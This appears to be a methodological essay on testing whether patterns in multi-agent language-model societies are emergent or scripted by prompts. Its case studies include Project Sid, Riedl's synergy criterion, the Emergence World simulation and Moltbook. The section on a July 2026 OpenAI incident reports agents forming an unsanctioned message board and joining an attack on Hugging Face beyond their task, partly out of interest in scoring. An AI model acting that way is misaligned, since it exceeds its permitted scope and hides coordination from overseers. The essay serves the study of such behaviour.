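It is less clear that the pattern needs interaction. De Marzo and colleagues also obtained a broad distribution when agents saw only names and no friend counts. Newcomers in that version knew nothing about earlier choices, so agents whose names the model favored probably collected most of the friends. Something similar could happen in the redesigned network if every newcomer prefers the same few friendly personas. Running it repeatedly with the same agents arriving in a different order would help to show whether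 interaction matters. If the same agents become popular every time, the names or personas probably explain the pattern. If the popular agents change from run to run while the distribution stays broad, later choices probably depend on earlier ones.

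## Can agents with assigned roles still show emergence?

Critics and defenders of emergence disagree about whether a persona is a script or a starting condition. If newcomers to a network keep befriending an agent whose persona makes it friendly, a critic will say that the researchers scripted its popularity. A defender will reply that they specified only its temperament, and that the other agents' choices made it popular.

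### The case on each side

Language models are good at playing characters, so telling an agent that it is a cautious guard is close to telling it to guard things cautiously. Some personas include the reported behavior outright, such as the cafe regular who always stops customers from smoking. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, the language models acting as judges often flagged even ordinary personality traits as steering.

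On the other hand, people also enter groups with existing jobs and temperaments, and those groups still develop a social life. The households in Schelling's segregation model had preferences from the start, yet they ended up more segregated than any of them required. Banning personas may also remove the differences that a division of labor needs, because copies of one model with identical prompts tend to behave alike.

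Whether agents with assigned roles show emergence depends largely on how far the reported pattern goes beyond their written personas. A farmer who farms is following the persona, but a grain market that forms among farmers and bakers may be emergent. The personas have to be read together, because a researcher who gives ten agents ten different jobs has already set up a division of labor, even though no single persona mentions one.

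### Three tests of a persona

| Test | What the researcher does | What a change in the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Takes the personas out, or gives every agent the same one | The pattern needs the differences in the text |
| Shuffle | Deals the same personas out to different agents | The pattern depends on who has which persona |
| Change the model | Keeps every persona and runs it on another model | The text alone doesn't determine the result |

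Removing the personas leaves the agents with a default manner, probably that of a helpful assistant. Giving all the agents the same persona avoids this and still tests whether the differences between them came from the persona text.

Shuffling personas among agents works best when names, homes and acquaintances stay fixed. Suppose a town elects a mayor in each of many runs, with the personas reshuffled each time. If the agent with the ambitious persona always wins, the persona largely determines the result. If the agent who lives beside the town hall always wins, the fixed setup largely determines it. The case for emergence is strongest when neither the persona nor the setup predicts the winner, but early conversations do.

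Repeating a simulation with a different model can mislead whether or not the results match. Two models may agree because they learned the same stereotype of an ambitious politician. If they disagree, the persona didn't determine the outcome, but the difference may come from the models' priors rather than from interaction between agents. Testing for an effect of interaction still requires a comparison with isolated or yoked agents.

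### Thirty villagers with one persona

An early experiment on professions used the second form of removal. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) put 30 agents in a Minecraft village for 20 minutes. Every agent had the same two traits: it was independent and preferred to work alone, and it let others know what it was doing. The agents also shared the same memories of where to find the farmland, forest, pasture and cave, and the same goal of surviving together in an efficient village.

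Every five to ten seconds, each agent chose a subgoal after reading summaries of what the others were doing. GPT-4o later read these subgoals in sets of five and labeled each agent with a role.

The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and mostly kept their roles. Since their personas were identical, differences in character can't explain why one farmed and another mined. When the researchers removed the module that let agents form profiles of one another, their roles became much more alike and didn't last. This is good evidence that the division of labor depended on information about other agents.

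The stability of the roles is less impressive, because the prompt for choosing a subgoal includes the instruction "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one or it's already been accomplished." If the agents without the social module received the same sentence, it can't have been sufficient on its own, but it probably helped. The trait of independence may also have nudged agents away from whatever their neighbors were doing. (The prompt forbade them to become builders as well. The researchers nevertheless report builders among the roles, so either some agents ignored the ban or GPT-4o mislabeled them.)

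Ahn and colleagues also changed the village's goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only when the goal was a military society, and curators and collectors only when it was an artistic one. The goal sentence the researchers wrote therefore largely determined which kinds of jobs appeared, but not which agent took each job.

Each condition had three simulations. Even if the social module made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that roles were more varied in every normal run than in any run without it. A very large gap would add some confidence, but each village counts as only one observation, however many agents it has.

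### Information that no single agent has

Agents that differ from one another may still be only a collection of individuals. One way to test for something more is to look for synergy, which is information available only from several agents together. For example, an observer has to see both of two coin flips to know whether they differ (their exclusive-or).

| First coin | Second coin | Do they differ? |
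|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | No |
| Heads | Tails | Yes |
| Tails | Heads | Yes |
| Tails | Tails | No |

An observer who sees only one coin still has an even chance of guessing right, so either coin alone provides zero bits of information about the answer. Seeing both coins reveals the answer and so provides one bit, all of which is synergy.

The opposite case is redundancy. If two agents always copy the same coin, either one tells the observer everything, and the second adds nothing.

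Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies this idea to groups of agents over time. The main test, which Riedl calls the practical criterion, is

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. Vₜ is some measure of the whole group in round *t*, and Xₖₜ is what agent *k* does in that round. The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next one. The sum adds up how well each agent's action alone predicts that next state. A positive score means that the group's present state provides more information about its next state than the sum of what the agents' actions provide individually.

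A negative score is inconclusive. If ten agents move in lockstep and the group alternates between too high and too low, the group's state provides one bit about the next round, but so does each agent's state. The score is then 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts the same shared bit ten times. This repeated subtraction could hide real synergy elsewhere.

### Two ways to shuffle the record

Scores based on short records can be positive by chance, so Riedl compares them with scores from shuffled records, called null models. The data can be arranged as a grid with a row for each round and a column for each agent.

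| Shuffle | What moves | What stays | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The guesses within each round, dealt out at random among the agents | The group's total in every round | Any agent's habit of guessing high or low |
| Time | The order of the rounds | The collection of guesses each agent made | The way one round leads to the next |

If the real record scores higher than the identity-shuffled ones, it matters which agent did what. If it scores higher than the time-shuffled ones, the order of events matters.

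In the main text, Riedl describes the time shuffle as keeping each agent's own dynamics while disrupting the alignment between agents. In the appendix's version, however, all the agents' rounds move together in short blocks, so simultaneous guesses stay aligned. An agent that reacted only to the feedback and ignored the others would also produce guesses in a meaningful order, so beating this null doesn't establish that the agents were adjusting to one another. Riedl partly addresses this with another baseline, a simulated agent that does nothing but halve the remaining range.

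### Ten agents and a hidden number

The experiment is a guessing game that psychologists had already used with people. Each of ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or see anyone else's guess. After each round they learn only whether the total was "too high" or "too low".

Identical agents usually can't win, because they all make the same guess. If the target is 123, ten agents total 120 when everyone guesses 12 and 130 when everyone guesses 13. To reach 123, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

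Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

- Plain: the rules, the agent's own past guesses with the feedback, and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- Persona: the same prompt, preceded by a paragraph about a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- Persona and others: the persona prompt, with an added instruction to think through what others might guess.

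With GPT-4.1, the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the number. But agents differed more from one another in the persona condition than in the plain one, with some consistently guessing higher or changing their guesses faster. The instruction to think about others increased these differences further. The results from the information measures were more complicated.

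| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above its null (P) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's next error (P) | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The first two rows show synergy without personas, and the evidence for it is weakest in the condition that asked for coordination. In the last row, that condition is the only one where the behavior of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error. Riedl interprets this as a change from synergy with little relation to the goal to coordination that serves it. But in that condition, three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair among them, and Riedl describes the resulting state as informationally redundant.

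The effect on the practical criterion is small. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The tiny P values come from a slight but consistent shift across hundreds of groups, with a median of about 0.07 bits above the shuffled records after Riedl removed time trends.

The ranking of the conditions also depends on the null model. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple time trends, pairwise synergy was significant in the plain and persona conditions but not in the third (P = 0.991). Against the mechanical guesser, only the third condition was significant (P = 0.025). The second comparison is more relevant to whether agents took account of one another, but the result needs to be replicated because it reverses with the choice of null model.

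### What the personas contributed

Riedl drew ten personas for each group from a pool of 20, which allowed a test close to shuffling. Neither the choice of personas nor their diversity had a detectable effect on a group's success or synergy. The personas seem to have served as labels that made the agents differ, whatever traits they described. This supports the view of a persona as a starting condition, but this is an easy case because traits such as a fondness for classical music don't help an agent guess a number.

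The added instruction is much closer to a script. Riedl summarizes it as thinking about what other agents might do, but in the full prompt he also tells the agent to consider whether others are guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Riedl then reports complementary behavior, which the agents had been told to aim for. The particular arrangement may well be emergent, because the prompt doesn't specify which agent should guess higher, and agents that can't see one another have to settle that through the feedback.

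No condition gave agents this instruction without personas, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction would have worked alone or needed the differences that the personas supplied.

### A scripted team can pass

The practical criterion uses only the record of behavior, so it can't show where coordination came from. Suppose one agent flips a coin each round. A second agent sees the result and is prompted to match it for ten rounds, do the opposite for the next ten, and so on. Let V be whether the two agents match.

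Neither agent's choice alone helps predict whether they will match in the next round. But V stays the same from one round to the next 90% of the time, so its current value provides about 0.53 bits of information about its next value. The score is therefore 0.53 − 0 − 0 = 0.53. Shuffling the record in blocks of two rounds would reduce the score to about 0.19, so the pair would easily score above the time-shuffled null, even though a researcher scripted the whole pattern.

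The test can distinguish a coordinated group from a mere collection of agents, but researchers still have to read the prompts and run ablations to tell whether the coordination emerged or was scripted.

### Synergy as the definition of emergence

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) proposed calling a system's behavior emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They want to use the same criterion for parts of a neural network, groups of agents, and people working with AI, because researchers who use "emergence" informally can't compare their claims or properly dispute them.

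The criterion is useful because it gives a number, which can be zero. It also allows for personas, since Riedl and Rosas accept that researchers may engineer the differences between agents by assigning roles.

But this definition excludes some of the best evidence for emergence. Once all 24 agents in the naming game use M, you can predict what the rest will say from any one of them. Riedl and Rosas state that perfectly synchronized parts can provide only redundant information. The settled convention is emergent under the working definition but would not be under this one, although the bargaining that led to it might be.

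The scripted pair also meets the definition, because the definition doesn't depend on who wrote the pattern. Riedl and Rosas tell researchers to rule out shared experimental cues and to randomize the personas or instructions before making a causal claim. Randomizing the second agent's instruction would show that the instruction causes the synergy, but the synergy would still be emergent by their definition.

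Researchers must also choose what counts as a part, which outcome matters, how far ahead to predict, and how to calculate redundancy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine these choices and ask researchers to report alternatives. Synergy is one kind of collective pattern, and testing for it is useful, but the test doesn't replace asking whether a pattern needs interaction and whether someone scripted it.

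### Ten roles in five worlds

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) uses the third persona test, changing the model, in a much larger simulation by the company Emergence AI. The simulation ran five towns for 15 days, each with the same ten characters, rules and starting resources. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. Agents could vote on laws, publish articles and trade credits, and they died if their energy ran out. They could also punch, steal and commit arson, though the rules prohibited all three.

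The crime counts below come from the company's own account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

All the Grok agents died within about four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive. Every world had the same roles, so the role texts alone can't explain why the endings were so different. Kade, the risk researcher, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions in the Grok world and never in the Claude world.

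The prompt also changed with the model, because it contains the line "Your brain is powered by", followed by the model's name. An agent might act partly on what it has learned about Grok or Claude. The researchers could check this by keeping the model and changing the name in that line.

### A law that was already in the role

Some of the behavior was nearly the same whichever model ran the agents. On the first day in the Claude world, the resource strategist, Flora, proposed an "Inaction Tax" on stagnant agents, and the town adopted it. Flora's assigned role was to push proposals for taxes and penalties, with the ultimate aim of "an economy where doing nothing is expensive". Under the town's starting constitution, stagnation was also a breach of the social contract. Akkil and colleagues nonetheless describe the first day's laws as spontaneous.

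In the mixed world, Flora had the same role but ran on a different model, Gemini. According to NDTV's *What Happens When AI Runs Society*, it introduced an Inaction Tax there too. This is about as clear evidence as this kind of test can provide that the law came from the agent's instructions.

The law's adoption in the Claude world adds little evidence of emergence, because agents there cast 98% of their votes in favor of proposals. A bargain in the mixed world is a better candidate. Flora offered Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, a tax exemption in return for information about two other agents. Building loyalty is part of Flora's role and trading secrets is part of Blackbox's, but neither role describes this deal, which required both agents.

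Akkil and colleagues also present a brick monument to dead agents as a constructive behavior that short tests would miss. Lovely, the agent that built it, had instructions to preserve shared history and act as the city's memory, so the impulse to commemorate came from its role. The role did not specify the deaths or the form of the monument.

In the experiment covered by Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the prompt gave each agent a role and a list of traits from the start. The article reports the researchers' explanation that the agents had ample time to develop distinct personality traits. But five agents in the Grok world had broken the rules by the end of the first day, so long-term development can't explain how the crime began there.

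### Model and role in the mixed world

Akkil and colleagues write that violation rates follow the model and not the role. The comparison between the single-model worlds supports an effect of the model, but the mixed world doesn't support ruling out the role. Two of its three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the researchers attribute to individual agents, while the third, Anchor, committed three. Violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's, so rates differed more than tenfold among agents on the same model. The total of 237 is well below the company's figure of 352 crimes, perhaps because the two counts use different rules or runs.

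The role text doesn't predict the order either. Anchor's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", and it recommends physical confrontations. Each role in this world ran on only one model, so nobody can separate the role's effect from the model's. Rotating the models among the roles would fix this. Four mixed worlds would be enough to run every role once on every model, but would give only one observation per combination.

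The same problem affects the claim that peaceful neighbors restrained the Grok agents, whose violation rate fell from 4.6% in their own world to 0.4% in the mixed one. The first figure averages over ten roles and the second over three. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both worlds.

The researchers' main evidence that bad behavior spreads comes from Kade, an agent that ran on Claude in the mixed world. After Flora burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, compared with none in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. If Kade had the same small tendency in both worlds, there would still be about a 26% chance of seeing none in 1,826 actions, so the counts are very weak evidence that bad behavior spread.

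The circumstances are more informative. Kade mentioned the fires when it made the threat, which looks like retaliation, and retaliation depends on interaction. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can also learn unsafe norms from their peers. Three acts by one agent against the agent that burned its home are weak evidence for that, especially since the other Claude agent in the same town committed no violations.

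### How many runs each world had

Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and they report one representative run per world. They add that the general behavior was consistent across runs, while specific values varied.

Suppose that every run of the Grok world ended in extinction. If the true chance of extinction is *q*, the chance of seeing it in all *n* runs is *q*ⁿ. The lowest value of *q* that the usual 5% standard would not reject is therefore

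q = 0.05^(1/n)

*q* could be as low as 37% with three runs, 55% with five, and 74% with ten. "Several" could mean any of these numbers of runs, so readers can't tell whether extinction is nearly certain with this setup or only fairly common.

The contrast between a town where everyone survives and one where everyone dies is probably not due to chance, since it recurred. But nobody outside the company can tell whether 683 crimes is typical of Gemini or whether another run would have had 300. The evidence from the mixed world is the weakest, because the report covers only one run with one assignment of models to roles. Akkil and colleagues describe their observations as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models.

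## Can the question be answered for societies outside the laboratory?

Emergence AI could rerun its towns with different roles or models. Nobody can do that with a public platform where thousands of strangers write instructions for their own agents, or with an incident that is already over. Researchers studying these cases have to rely on records such as message times and any surviving instructions. Sometimes they also get a natural experiment, an informative change in conditions that they didn't arrange.

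The evidence was incomplete in two cases from 2026. Researchers studying the social network Moltbook had millions of messages but not the owners' instructions. Investigators of a July incident at OpenAI knew the instructions and could read the agents' written reasoning, but they could not run the main model.

### Moltbook and the heartbeat

Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit, opened to AI agents in January 2026. Within days, agents were posting about their own consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and the obsolescence of humanity, and many people took this as emergent behavior, though humans could have written or directed the posts. Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. An owner with the average of 88 agents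 could make them look like a community by writing one set of instructions.

Li tried to identify human influence from timing. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a schedule known as its heartbeat. Moltbook's instruction file set a minimum of four hours between visits. On each visit the agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again. An owner can also prompt the agent at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured the rhythm with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between an account's posts:

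CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

Two invented accounts with the same mean interval show the difference:

| Account | Hours between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a schedule | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Posts when its owner prompts it | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.78 | 1.44 |

Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a CoV above 1 as a sign of human influence. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the five posts needed for a classification. Over fourteen days, 15.3% of these looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

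### Other causes of irregular posting

The heartbeat determines when an agent checks the site, but not when it posts. Suppose an agent checks every four hours and has the same chance *p* of posting each time. The CoV of its intervals is then

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half of its visits has a CoV of 0.71, which Li's method classifies as ambiguous. The method would classify it as autonomous only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its visits. Skipping visits at random can't push the CoV above 1, but an agent that posts much more on some days than on others could have a CoV above 1 without human prompting.

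Moltbook's outage of about 44 hours in early February could also push an agent's CoV above 1. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second, but not the interval that spans the outage. If that interval stayed in, an agent that posted every four hours for a total of twelve days, interrupted by one 48-hour gap, would have a mean interval of 4.6 hours and a standard deviation of 5.1 hours. Its CoV would be 1.11, so Li would have classified it as human-influenced.

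The method can also misclassify a person's advertising script as autonomous, because the script may run on a timer. The accounts that Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, nearly twice the six posts expected from an account that visits every four hours and posts once per visit. Many of them were probably running on some other schedule.

Timing is better evidence of coordination between accounts. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all the comments Li had collected by February 5, nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to do that by chance, so those comments were probably the output of a script rather than social activity among agents.

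### The outage as validation

Li had no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous, and relied mainly on the outage to validate the method. When Moltbook restarted, it had reset every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were actively running the irregular accounts.

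The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% that Li reports for all classifiable accounts. More seriously, any account that posted before the outage and again soon after it has that long gap in its record. The gap raises the account's CoV, so these accounts may look irregular because of the outage.

Li also treats the opposite order of return as support for the method. The share of autonomous-looking accounts reached 47.9% between February 3 and 6, which Li attributes to heartbeat agents that "required no manual reconfiguration" and came back before their owners did. The outage didn't test the method if either order of return would have confirmed it. The length of the outage is also uncertain, since the start and end times in Li's methods section are 68 hours apart.

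Li compared timing with two other possible signs of human influence, the content of the posts and the type of Twitter account that owned the agent. Neither was significantly associated with timing (P = 0.20 and P = 0.42). Li concludes that the three signs capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements at regular intervals. But it seems more likely that at least one of the three is a poor measure. Li chose content and account type because they should correlate with human influence, and if all three signs did, they would probably correlate somewhat with one another.

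### Who posted first

Li's best-known finding is that none of the six viral phenomena examined came from a clearly autonomous account. For each one, Li used keywords to find the earliest post, checked the timing of the account behind it, and compared how common the topic was before and after the outage.

| Phenomenon | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of content after the outage |
|---|---|---|
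| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold |

Only four of the first accounts had a timing classification. If four classifiable accounts were picked at random, the chance that none would look autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%, so the finding is no evidence that people started these topics, even if the classifications are right. The first account to use a keyword also may not have been the one that made the topic popular.

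The declines after the outage are also inconclusive. Li interprets them as a sign that the topics depended on people who had to reconnect their agents. But "my human" fell more than most, even though Li attributes that phrase to the platform, because Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Novelty wearing off could also explain a decline in any of the six.

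People may well have written many of the famous posts, since they could easily do so, but Li's data don't establish this for these six topics.

### Autonomous agents with written instructions

Even a perfect timing test would show only whether a person prompted a post, not whether the idea in it came from a person. Each OpenClaw agent has a persona file that sets its tone, interests and boundaries. Moltbook's own file also included a suggestion that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life". An agent that wakes on schedule, reads those files and posts about machine consciousness is autonomous in Li's sense, but it may only be following instructions. An owner who tells an agent to post, without saying what, has influenced the timing but not the content.

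For this reason, the instruction file is better evidence about the phrase "my human" than the timing data. If Moltbook had removed only that suggestion, researchers would have had a useful natural experiment, close to deleting a sentence from a prompt. The outage was a weaker test because it affected every account at once and changed too many other things.

Persona files also weaken claims that agents form communities on their own. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), an early analysis of more than 150,000 Moltbook agents found that they formed communities "without human intervention" around subjects such as travel, finance and AI identity. But an agent whose owner gave it an interest in finance can end up in a finance forum without any influence from other agents. To rule that out, researchers would need to run the persona tests that are possible in a laboratory, or at least have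 access to the files.

### Did Moltbook agents change one another?

A pattern can depend on interaction only if agents respond to what others do. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such responses on Moltbook. They define socialization as a change in an agent's observable behavior caused by sustained interaction, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway.

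Li and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook ignored community feedback and barely adapted to the agents they interacted with, and that no account had lasting influence. The average content of the site did stabilize quickly, with each day's average post nearly identical in meaning to the next day's, though individual posts still varied widely. But an average over tens of thousands of posts a day would be steady even if no agent ever read another's work, so this stability isn't evidence of a shared culture. Li and colleagues suggest that what an agent writes about depends on its underlying model or initial prompt. If so, much of what looked like culture on the site was not emergent under the working definition, whether or not people were prompting the agents.

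*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, partly contradicts this. After one of their posts received many upvotes, agents posted more, and their next posts strayed further from their stated personas. Agents also adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies.

The two studies may be measuring different things, since an agent can post more often without changing what it writes about. *MoltNet*'s results also have explanations that don't involve agents influencing one another. An owner who sees a popular post may prompt the agent to write more, and a thread on a divisive subject may attract hostile replies regardless of the early ones. Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning upvotes at random, if the platform agreed.

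Resemblance to human communities is even weaker evidence of emergent behavior. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyzed about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, along with some differences. But several processes can produce the same regularity, as in the growing networks of De Marzo and colleagues.

### The message board of July 2026

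In July 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to produce it.

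The evidence that nobody ordered this cooperation is much better than any available for Moltbook. According to METR, the instructions gave each agent a task and required it to use only one specified method. OpenAI had not given these agents a way to communicate, and many wrote in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task.

The investigators could also trace how some conventions spread from one agent to another, much as Park and colleagues traced the party invitations in Smallville. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox, a place on the board for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the board's main list had grown too long. About eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within minutes an agent inspected it and decided to adopt the convention itself. The agents' written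 reasoning makes this a fairly clear case of a practice spreading by imitation.

By then, many agents were following orders from other agents. While it was active, one coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received an assignment from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. No person wrote those assignments, so this division of labor counts as emergent under the working definition.

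### What the agents had learned in training

The agents may have learned to cooperate before July, even though they weren't instructed to. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) it attributes the unauthorized communication to generalization from that training. Such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that the July agents had been trained while an earlier unintended board existed. That board began in May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file.

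By July, the model may have had a learned tendency to look for other agents and leave them messages. Such a model prior would make the appearance of a board less surprising.

A natural experiment supports this interpretation. OpenAI cleared the old board in early July while dealing with a security problem. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had started two new boards, and the agent behind the main one didn't know about the other, so the old messages weren't needed for a board to form. The tasks probably contributed too, since 93% of those discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. This model probably tends to start some kind of board when it is stuck on such tasks. The board's conventions and division of labor depended more on what the agents wrote to one another.

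### Judging motives from written reasoning

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The model found that 97 agents were interested in how the test was scored and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

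According to the classifications, which the investigators had no time to check in detail, most agents joined because they expected something useful for their tasks, and relatively few because another agent told them to. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made the classifications, also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and warns that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

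An agent might also mention the scoring system but join mainly because the board was full of messages about the attack. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". In Vaid's controlled experiments, agents cheated more after seeing a cheat work. Those results make that kind of influence plausible, but they can't show how much it mattered here.

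### The experiments nobody could run

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't restart an agent at the moment it found the board and show it an empty board, or one with the messages about the attack removed. They also couldn't compare the model with a version from before May, which might have shown whether it learned the habit from the earlier board. The agreed scope didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training.

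GPT-5.6 Sol was available, and experiments with it could show whether a related model behaves similarly, but not what caused the behavior of the model that did most of the work.

The existing records might still allow a comparison between agents that used the board and agents that didn't. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used it, and some of them presumably had the same unsolvable tasks. If they rarely looked for similar outside help, that would suggest the board changed what agents did, although agents that found it may already have been more persistent. OpenAI selected the transcripts it gave METR by searching for signs of the board or the attack, and METR analyzed only agents that had used the board. METR could therefore report that over 90% of the 533 agents already active there joined the attack, but it could not report how many would have tried something similar alone.

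## A study design that combines the tests

A team that builds its own simulated society can plan comparisons before the first run and test several explanations in one study. It can, for example, rerun the society with the messages removed, which nobody could do with the July message board. Suppose a team wants to claim that agents sharing a resource develop a norm of punishing those who take too much. This example and its results are invented, but the team's problems come from real studies.

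Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built something similar in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Ten agents fish a shared lake, can punish one another, and vote on a community policy. The prompt tells each agent to "decide whether to punish others who violate these standards", and some agents start with the personal strategy "Follow the community guidelines strictly". Gupta and colleagues mainly compare how long villages of different models survive, which is still a fair comparison because every village gets the same wording. But that wording would undermine a claim that the agents came up with the idea of punishing offenders themselves.

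### A claim that could fail

In the invented study, 20 agents fish a lake for 40 rounds. In each round, an agent decides how much to take, then sees what three randomly chosen agents took and whom they punished. It can send each of them a one-sentence message. It can also pay one coin to take three coins from one of them, or to give one of them three. Without the gift option, punishment would be the only use for a spare coin, which would hint that agents should punish. The fish left in the lake breed, so overfishing lowers everyone's later catches.

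"A norm of punishment emerges" is too vague to fail, because any punishment at all would seem to confirm it. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, ran a public goods game in which 52% of punishments hit players who were already contributing at least their group's average. Those agents punished, but not in the way a norm against free-riding would predict. The invented team therefore measures whom the agents punish:

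selectivity = share of over-takers punished − share of other agents punished

An over-taker is an agent that takes more than a twentieth of what the lake can regrow in a round. If agents punish 40% of the over-takers they see and 10% of the others, selectivity is the difference, 30 percentage points.

The team predicts that when agents aren't told whom to punish, selectivity over the last ten rounds will be at least 10 points higher in live societies than among yoked agents, which receive recorded messages. A smaller gap would count against the claim. That could easily happen, because punishers sacrifice some of their own payoff even when punishing helps the group. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on public goods games, calls this a second-order dilemma. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the chance to punish slightly reduced agents' contributions.

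If the norm succeeds, there might be no offenders left to punish by round 31. The team therefore also asks each agent at the end what it would do about a villager that took twice the limit, and decides beforehand when to use those answers.

Choosing the outcome measure in advance matters because related measures can move in opposite directions. Liu, Shang and colleagues added a sentence to their players' profiles saying they were willing to spend to make a point, even at a cost. The average contribution rose by 1.45 credits out of 20, but the share of decisions in which players contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points. A researcher who chose the measure afterwards could have reported either more cooperation or less. Liu, Shang and colleagues had registered the share of decisions as their measure, so they reported that the prediction failed.

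### The arms of the experiment

That one sentence also raised the number of punishments from 6.7 per run to about 22, which shows why the invented team needs to vary its instructions. It uses three versions of one line in the prompt:

| Arm | Line in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | "Villagers should punish those who take more than their share." |
| Neutral | "Villagers often talk about the weather when they bring in their nets." |
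| Reversed | "Villagers should not punish those who take more than their share." |

The reversed line differs from the original by one word, so both mention punishment and fair shares. If only the mention of punishment matters, the two arms will score alike. Each of the ten societies in an arm gets its own paraphrase of the line, so that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one wording. When Liu, Shang and colleagues tried 26 wordings of a dislike of inequality, half moved contributions in the opposite direction from the other half.

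The team runs each instruction arm with live and with yoked agents. A yoked agent receives the catches, punishments and messages that the agent in the same seat of a live society received, so every yoked group has a live partner. That makes six combinations and 60 groups. The team then adds four checks, all with the neutral line:

- Simulators see the rules and a list of catches but no messages, and act as they think the researchers expect villagers to act by the end.
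- A recognition probe, in a separate session, asks the model what the study is about and which result the researchers hope for. The team repeats it for every persona.
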